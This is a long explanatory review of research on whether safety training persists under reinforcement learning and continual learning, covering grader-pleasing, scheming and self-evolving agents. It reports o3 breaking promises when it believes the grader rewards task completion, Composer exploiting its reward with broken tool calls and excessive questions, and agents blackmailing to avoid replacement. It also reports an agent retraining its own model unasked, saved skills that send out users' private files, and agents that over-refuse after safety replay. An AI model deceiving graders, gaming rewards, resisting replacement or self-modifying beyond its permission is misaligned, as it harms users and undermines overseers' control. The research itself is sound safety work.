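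The paper tested this on features inside a model trained on grade-school mathematics with reinforcement learning. It tracked one feature that initially correlated with correct answers, one that correlated with wrong answers and one that correlated with neither. The initial correlation predicted the direction in which training moved each feature, but not how far or along what path. The test lasted only 20 training steps and covered a few features, none of which was a motive in any ordinary sense.

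### Why varied training may favor pleasing the grader

*Physics of RL*, a post about toy models of reinforcement learning, considers whether a motive works across many tasks or only a few. It assumes that a model sometimes reasons about how to get reward and otherwise relies on task-specific skills. If the reasoning carries over between tasks and the skills don't, training on varied tasks favors the reasoning.

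A simplified version shows why. Let *p* be the share of answers in which the model reasons about the grader. Each training step raises the log-odds of this, ln(p / (1 − p)), by

0.2 × p × (1 − p) × gap

where the gap is the extra reward that this reasoning earns. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 1% each time the model practices that kind of task, as the model learns to do the task properly. Training always lasts 100,000 steps, which the developer divides evenly among the kinds of task. The table shows how often the model ends up reasoning about the grader:

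| Kinds of task | Starts at 1% | Starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 10% |
| 200 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With more kinds of task, the model practices each one less often, so the gap takes longer to close. Meanwhile, every task strengthens the same habit of reasoning about the grader. If that habit is ten times rarer at the start, it needs roughly ten times as many kinds of task to take over. The change is also abrupt, so a developer might see a minor problem after training the model on ten kinds of task and a nearly universal one after training it on 20.

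This argument assumes that reasoning about the grader earns extra reward from the start. If it doesn't, varied training would not help it spread. Reasoning about the grader might also rely on the same skills as ordinary work, in which case it might have no advantage once the model had those skills. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also generalizes well, though it is not reward-seeking. Varied training should favor anything useful that carries over between tasks, including an honest effort to work out what the user wants. Trying to please the grader has a particular advantage on tasks that the model can't yet do properly or that the grader scores wrongly.

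The post's author says nobody should take the details seriously until experiments have measured these quantities. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a more formal attempt. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in reinforcement learning, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

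This result is awkward for anyone relying on continued reinforcement. Developers who follow the earlier advice to make safety examples as varied as possible, so that the behavior survives everywhere, may also favor the motive that earns reward from any grader.

### Did the grader gain influence over o3?

Højmark and colleagues tested whether training had moved a real model toward pleasing its grader. They fine-tuned models on made-up memos, news articles and papers so that the models absorbed false beliefs about the grader. Telling a model what the grader likes works less well, because a capable model may recognize the test and behave as it thinks the testers want. The documents described what people or graders prefer but not what AI systems do, so the models had no example to imitate.

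In early versions of the experiment, a model that learned that the grader likes double quotation marks in code might have inferred that users like them too, and used them to please users. So Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotes in a larger share of its code than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over users'.

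Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean toward the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it means the method is not perfectly reliable.

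They then applied it to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed little between versions when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, which counts against the explanation that the later versions had merely absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

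In another experiment, the two beliefs concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
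| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that kept promises for their own sake would have similar rates in both columns. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and a test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report gave a similar result. If the developers had tested the late version only after it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early one.

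This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model's behavior depends on, but it is not quite a test of the claim about continued reinforcement. The run rewarded o3 for success at tasks, and the grader's influence grew under that kind of reward. The run did not reward honesty, so an honest motive had no regular reward to preserve it. A matching run that also rewarded honesty might have preserved an honest motive, or it might have produced a model that was equally attentive to the grader and had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

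The method also can't distinguish a grader-pleaser from a schemer, since both care about what the grader rewards while it has power over them. A model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell them apart either. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

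Training models to cheat made their behavior depend more on their beliefs about the grader. On choices of coding style, those beliefs shifted the behavior of the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points and the behavior of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

### Why better coverage may not help

The usual way to fix a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different results. If the coin appears in a different place in each level, running right no longer reliably earns reward, and the agent has to learn to look for the coin. Højmark and colleagues argue that this fails for a grader-pleaser because the grader's verdict determines the reward in every situation, so a model that predicts the verdict correctly does well in all of them.

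Developers can also look for bad motives with tests that they keep out of training, and change the training if a model fails. The behavior that earns a grader-pleaser the most reward may then prevent its release. But *The behavioral selection model* points out that repeated testing also favors models that hide their motives well. A schemer wants its developers to release it, so it has a reason to pass any test it can recognize. If developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, they may just teach it to behave well in tests.

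### Could reward strengthen a good motive instead?

The same facts also support a more hopeful view than the one argued so far. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded answer. If a model already answers honestly because it cares about honesty, and seldom thinks about graders, rewarding its honest answers should mostly strengthen that motive. In the first column of the table above, a habit that begins in 1% of answers gains almost nothing from training on a single kind of task. A good motive that starts out much more common than the alternative could stay that way for a long time, as long as the grader seldom rewards the alternative much more.

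There is some reason to think models begin this way. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, honest answers may strengthen the idea of an honest character, which brings other good traits with it. The late version of o3 shows that a model can move away from its original character, but that run had no safety training to prevent this.

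A faulty reward can also leave a model's motive unchanged. Suppose a test contains an error, and a model that wants to help its developers loses reward for giving the correct answer. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that training might then lead the model to believe the developers wanted the wrong answer. The developers could check for this by telling the model clearly that they want correct answers. A model with a mistaken belief should then stop giving wrong ones, but a model that wants to please the grader may not.

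The schemer may also be less stable than it looks. It needs extra reasoning, such as "please the grader only while that serves my real goal". According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, training never uses the part about when to stop. Without reinforcement to protect it, that part of the bad motive might atrophy and leave an ordinary grader-pleaser. Developers shouldn't depend on this, though, because sleeper agents can keep behaviors that training never triggers, and a capable schemer might rehearse its real goal whenever it reasons about how to act.

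The broad gains in OpenAI's study of rewarding good traits fit the hopeful view, but they are gains in behavior, and a grader-pleaser would also do well on many of the 53 tests if it could tell that they were tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained open models on a similar mixture for 100 steps. With GPT-OSS-20B they reproduced the main results, including better scores on alignment tests and more resistance to prompts that tried to give the model a bad character. The results were much weaker with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

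### Teaching the reason before rewarding the behavior

If reward doesn't determine the motive behind a behavior, developers might determine it by other means. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on identical conversations about cheese. The conversations expressed preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could come from a liking for cheap things, for American things or just for certain cheeses.

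Before the fine-tuning, one copy trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy later preferred affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, which the cheese conversations never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less, so the conversations strengthened the effect of the documents.

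The same approach reduced harmful behavior in tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a company's email agent can avoid being replaced by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Training on documents about the intended values, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively.

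Explaining the reasons for a rule in the training documents seems to leave a model less room to misread it. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with the same rules plus explanations, and with the same rules broken into many detailed subrules. Models trained on the bare list sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with the bare list, 12% with detailed subrules and 2% with explanations.

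These experiments show that what a model learns early can determine which motive it takes from later examples, at least for a while. They don't show that the motive lasts through reinforcement learning, because the later training was by imitation. The advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 up to 80,000 conversations with written reasoning, the version without the documents did about as well on the harmful-action test. Both rates were close to zero, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference in motive.

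### Changing the motives that a model tries out

Some alignment researchers want to influence a model's motives during reinforcement learning. As a model tries out different actions in training, it also tries out different reasons for acting. Developers already put great effort into getting models to try better actions, since that raises performance, but they have less incentive to care about the reasons.

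One method is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit a behavior the developer would otherwise condemn, as Jose and Stastny's instructions did. A model that cheats with permission has less reason to become a cheater in general. Developers could also write tasks that a helpful and honest assistant would want to do well, and fix tasks that reward cheating. A more experimental idea is to find the internal features associated with a model's character and send any updates that affect them to a separate set of weights, which the developer can inspect and discard after training.

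These methods are appealing because they needn't reduce the reward available to a well-behaved model. If a developer forbids the best-scoring actions but keeps rewarding the score, training pushes the model to get around the rule, for example by hiding what it does. There is less of this pressure when the developer changes the model's reason for an action instead of forbidding it.

Grading the model's written reasoning for good motives is riskier. The grader rewards reasoning that looks caring, and a model can learn to write such reasoning without having the motive. Developers would then lose one of their few clues to the model's motives. A model that protects its own goals, as Ruthenis predicts, might also do some of this shaping itself.

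These proposals also assume that training largely determines a model's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 post, acknowledges that the selection account leaves out reflection, and that a model's deliberation about what it wants might matter more than anything training selected.

Li and colleagues' cheese models would offer an easy way to test whether reward preserves a motive. A researcher could reward both copies for the same cheese preferences through a long stage of reinforcement learning, with mathematics and code mixed in, and then test them again on art, transportation and politics. If both still preferred the same cheeses but no longer differed on those other topics, the reward would have preserved the behavior but not the motive. The researcher could then add Højmark and colleagues' documents to see whether either copy would switch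 to Brie after learning that the grader likes it.

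## What keeps safety training in place when a deployed system goes on learning?

For most chatbots, training ends before release, and so does any reward for safe behavior. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers freeze the weights of their leading models at that point, so praising a chatbot doesn't change them. Companies do update their models, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes updating as a separate phase, in which they collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, test it and release it. A behavior stored in frozen weights needs no reinforcement because nothing changes the weights.

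The separation between training and deployment is starting to break down. A developer may keep updating a deployed model's weights based on users' reactions, an agent may write notes for itself and read them later, and the next model may be trained on this one's outputs. Whether safe behavior survives then depends on what the new signal rewards.

### Weight updates from users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its coding model Composer this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the updated model and releases it. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests edits, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next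 step.

In a live comparison, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Training on signals like these rewards what the user wants. That supports safe behavior when the user would notice a lapse, such as the agent deleting the wrong files. It probably discourages refusing harmful requests, since someone who is refused malware is likely to send a dissatisfied reply. People who are harmed by the code but never see the session have no influence on the reward.

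Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Under a method like Olmo 3's, a failed answer becomes less likely but a discarded one doesn't, so training favors a broken call over a failed answer. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward never penalized code it had not written. Asking first was the careful behavior in Plaut's experiment, but Composer did it too much, and the engineers changed the reward after they saw the number of edits falling. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, so each exploit turns into a bug report. This is plausible for failures that annoy users, but a slow loss of refusals would produce few complaints.

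An agent with enough access can retrain its own model unasked. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), from the security company Irregular, describes a test in which one open model ran both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The application got every test query wrong, and the researchers told the agent only that users were receiving incorrect outputs. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and put the new version into service, which also changed future copies of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose this when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the code offered an obvious fix. Irregular also showed that such retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. A model could therefore lose a trained refusal without any developer deciding to retrain it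 or to stop rewarding refusals.

### Notes and skills that agents write for themselves

Learning through notes is more common. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, systems that keep memories and revise their own instructions are already arriving, usually with a person approving the changes. These systems are cheap, and people can read and undo what the system has learned. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw can load "skills", files that describe how to do recurring tasks, and Hermes has a built-in process for writing them.

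When a deployed agent learns by saving notes, its weights stay the same, so no gradient can damage its refusals. But the notes go into the prompt, where the model treats them as examples. The agent mostly saves what worked, and a refused task leaves no procedure to save, so notes from ordinary work contain many examples of acting and few of declining.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured the effect. They let agents built on seven models save notes from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. Attack success rates rose for all seven. To check whether a longer prompt was responsible, they also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length for five of the models. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks:

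| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The rates rose soon after the agents began saving notes and did not fall back, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Giving an agent more notes at a time made it less safe. But some of the rise reflects greater skill. Zhao and colleagues examined household tasks in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, to notes that fixed the format of the agent's output. In those cases, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task without refusing it.

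Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had saved strategies from ordinary software tasks for three rounds, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so more than half of the requests the agent no longer refused did not lead to a successful attack.

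They also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and noted that refunds lead to high ratings. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues trained models on tasks the models had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A single note can change an agent's behavior at once, so a developer who watches for a gradual trend might get no warning.

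In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a habit beforehand protects it. They trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then let it build up a history of easy problems before testing it on hard ones. The scoring deducted 0.7 points for each use of the tool and 0.2 for each answer without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore lowered the score on problems the model could solve anyway, but was worthwhile on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

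After five easy problems, tool use had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2% in a version trained by reinforcement learning, from 59.2% to 28.7% in one trained by preference tuning, and from 45.2% to 24.8% in the original model. Reinforcement learning had made the model use tools more often, but after the easy problems that version used them less often than the original did. Using a calculator-like tool isn't a safety behavior, but a trained habit of checking with the user could weaken in the same way.

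In another of their tests, eight agents chose in each round whether to collude, and colluders profited only if enough others joined them. Training against collusion reduced it at first. Collusion rose again when two or four colluders were enough, because early successes encouraged the other agents, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. The agents' later behavior depended more on what the environment rewarded than on what they had learned before.

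To show that saved material causes harm, researchers need to compare an agent that saves material with a matching agent that saves nothing. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The agents that updated themselves completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents, but they behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the 720 tests, while the unchanged agents never did. These results exaggerate the safety gap, because the procedure searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the updated one would fail. Across all 3,435 task versions the search tried, the failure rates were 32% for the updated agents and 24% for the unchanged ones, which is probably closer to the real difference.

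Updates to the agent's skills were the riskiest, with failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for changes to its instructions and 37% for changes to its memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when someone asked it to.

An attacker can also use saved skills to make harm outlast the original request. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent to add a small program that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup on a fresh copy of the project, and the agent sends that person's settings out too. Without the skill, the same request is safe. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods on sequences that alternated malicious and ordinary tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 then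 caused harm on ordinary tasks in a new session.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists a source that reports eleven case studies from a live laboratory, but it's hard to know how often agents in daily use drift this way.

### Models that learn from earlier models

Developers probably train almost all current language models partly on text from older ones, according to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026). They typically have a model attempt problems with checkable answers, then add the successful attempts to the next model's training data. This process selects for correct answers and does not appear to favor safe behavior.

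A model trained on another model's correct answers may also pick up that model's character. Forethought cites experiments in which a new model picked up the intentions of the model that wrote its training text, even after the researchers had removed every case in which the older model acted on them. Good or bad character could pass to the next generation this way without being rewarded directly. Models may also learn how they are supposed to behave from what people write about them online.

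Continued reinforcement can also pass through people, when users and companies give developers reasons to go on rewarding a behavior in each new model. People get used to how a chatbot behaves and complain when it changes, which made it hard for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. Other companies often build software on the assumption that a model will refuse blatantly harmful requests, and they would have to add their own filters if its successor did not. Within the developer, many teams must agree to change the rules for a model's behavior, and the old rules have already been tested in billions of conversations. If the public expects a chatbot to be politically impartial, a company that drops this invites protest.

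Forethought also sees a risk in this. Rules that suit today's models might end up governing far more capable ones, particularly if several generations followed one another within months and the people in charge copied the old rules because they had no time to write new ones. It also acknowledges that developers can probably override a narrow, visible behavior with new training data, and that users' habits protect only the uses that already exist. The argument is mostly conceptual, so it is hard to judge how strong these effects are. They also operate between models and would do little for a single agent rewriting its own notes.

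### Would open-ended learning wear away a good character?

Steven Byrnes expects much more serious erosion from a kind of learning that current systems may not be able to do. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he describes scientific progress as generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Human groups do this for centuries without a teacher. When he wrote the review, he thought public models could accumulate new ideas only within a single context window (the text a model can take into account at once) or when a developer trained them.

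Byrnes argues that notes can't replace weight updates. He describes a long line of capable adults from a time before linear algebra, each of whom works for one hour and may leave notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent linear algebra, because nobody can absorb so many interlocking new concepts in an hour, however good the notes are. A system that invents new fields would therefore need to keep updating its weights. No human text about those fields would exist to train on, so some objective would have to determine which ideas were good. As learning went on, updates from that objective would come to make up nearly all of the system's training. Byrnes expects them to dilute the niceness it got from human text until it pursued the objective ruthlessly.

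A fixed amount of character training would become a negligible share of a run as the run grew longer. Ten thousand steps are 10% of a run of 100,000 steps but 0.01% of a run of 100 million.

However, Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way. For models that don't, he thinks early character training, together with continued training and prompting, will more likely than not keep them nice. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't clearly refute his doubt, because he had already made an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can give perfect feedback.

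*When Memories Get Good* argues that, for most practical purposes, a deployed system can learn through context and memory instead of weight updates. If so, the model's original character would stay in its weights, though experiments by Zhao and by Shao suggest that notes alone can weaken that character's effect on behavior.

Another approach is to let the weights change but keep character training in the mix for as long as learning continues, so that its share of the training never falls toward zero. A model might also strengthen its character by checking its own work against it, much as people often strengthen their values by interpreting new experiences through them.

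Byrnes has two objections to this. He argues that character training works because in human writing a promise to be honest usually comes before honest words. The further a model drifts from its pretraining, the less reason we have to expect that link to hold. A developer could use a fixed judge model instead, but strong training would produce answers that fool the judge, and weak training would eventually fail to correct the drift.

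If the rebuilding argument is right, character training should continue, but it works only if the signal stays reliable, an assumption Byrnes disputes. The late version of o3 gives him some support, because its honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. Character training seems more promising if people keep updating the judge and checking it against their own judgments, though the system would then no longer be learning without human input.

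### Comparing the maintenance measures

Small losses add up if nothing repairs them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its safe behavior each generation. After 50 generations, it retains about 60% (0.99^50). At Cursor's fastest pace, 50 updates would take about ten days, though nothing suggests that Composer loses safety at this rate.

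Now suppose that the developer also restores a tenth of whatever is missing at each update. The share *x* of safe behavior settles where

x = 0.99x + 0.1 × (1 − 0.99x)

which gives about 92%, however many updates follow. A modest repair is enough if it happens every time. The main measures differ in what they use to make that repair:

| Measure | Signal it keeps alive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
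| Replaying safety data in every update | Reward for the safe behavior itself | Can cause needless refusals |
| Retraining for safety at intervals | The same reward, some of the time | Leaves the behavior unprotected between rounds |
| Limiting distance from a reference model | A pull toward whatever the reference model does | Usually covers only the current data |
| Regression tests before each update | None, but they can block a bad update | Miss small losses and untested situations |

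Replay has the most direct support. In ordinary training, a small share of replayed examples can be enough, as in OpenAI's study of rewarding good traits. Zhao and colleagues tested the equivalent for notes by giving agents 50 harmful tasks and having them save what happened. Agents that saved only successful attempts at harmful tasks became steadily less safe. Saving refusals, alone or alongside those attempts, prevented much of the rise in attack success, but it also made the agents refuse too often and so complete fewer ordinary tasks. A better mixture might include notes about sensitive requests that the agent was right to carry out.

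Retraining at intervals has had mixed results. After a model had trained on tasks it generated itself, Shao and colleagues gave it a round of safety training, but its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the starting level. Yong and Bach's repair worked far better, so the result evidently depends on the method and the kind of damage. The interval also matters. In the 1% example, a full repair every 10 updates would keep the level above 90%, while one every 50 would let it fall to 60% before each repair.

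Limiting how far a model's answers move from those of a reference model makes sense because the change in answers was the best predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. The limit is harder to apply to a system that learns indefinitely. If the reference is the previous version, every update can stay within the limit while the total distance keeps growing. If the reference is the original model, the limit eventually prevents the system from learning much. The limit would have to cover safety prompts as well as the current task, which again means keeping safety data.

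None of this constrains an agent that learns through notes, since its weights don't change. The closest equivalent is an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently. When Shao and colleagues added this instruction, their coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, but both were still far from their original levels.

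Cursor already runs regression tests on each new version of Composer before releasing it, although the only test that Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which measures coding. Regression tests easily miss gradual losses. If a model refuses 95% of 500 harmful requests, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a one-point drop looks like noise. A developer who compares each version only with the one before could approve 20 such drops in a row. Comparing every version with the original model as well would catch the decline early, and keeping old versions would let the developer undo it.

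The same kind of check can cover skills. Mao and colleagues built a system that deletes or narrows unsafe steps when an agent writes a skill, then ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent reuses them. It cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks in those sessions. A version that took more care to preserve useful steps still reduced the harm rate by 16 percentage points and kept task completion within 1.3 points of the unprotected system.

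Das and colleagues instead monitored the agent's written reasoning for unresolved risks. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory but only 55% of those that came from skills, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the dangerous step is inside the tool it calls.
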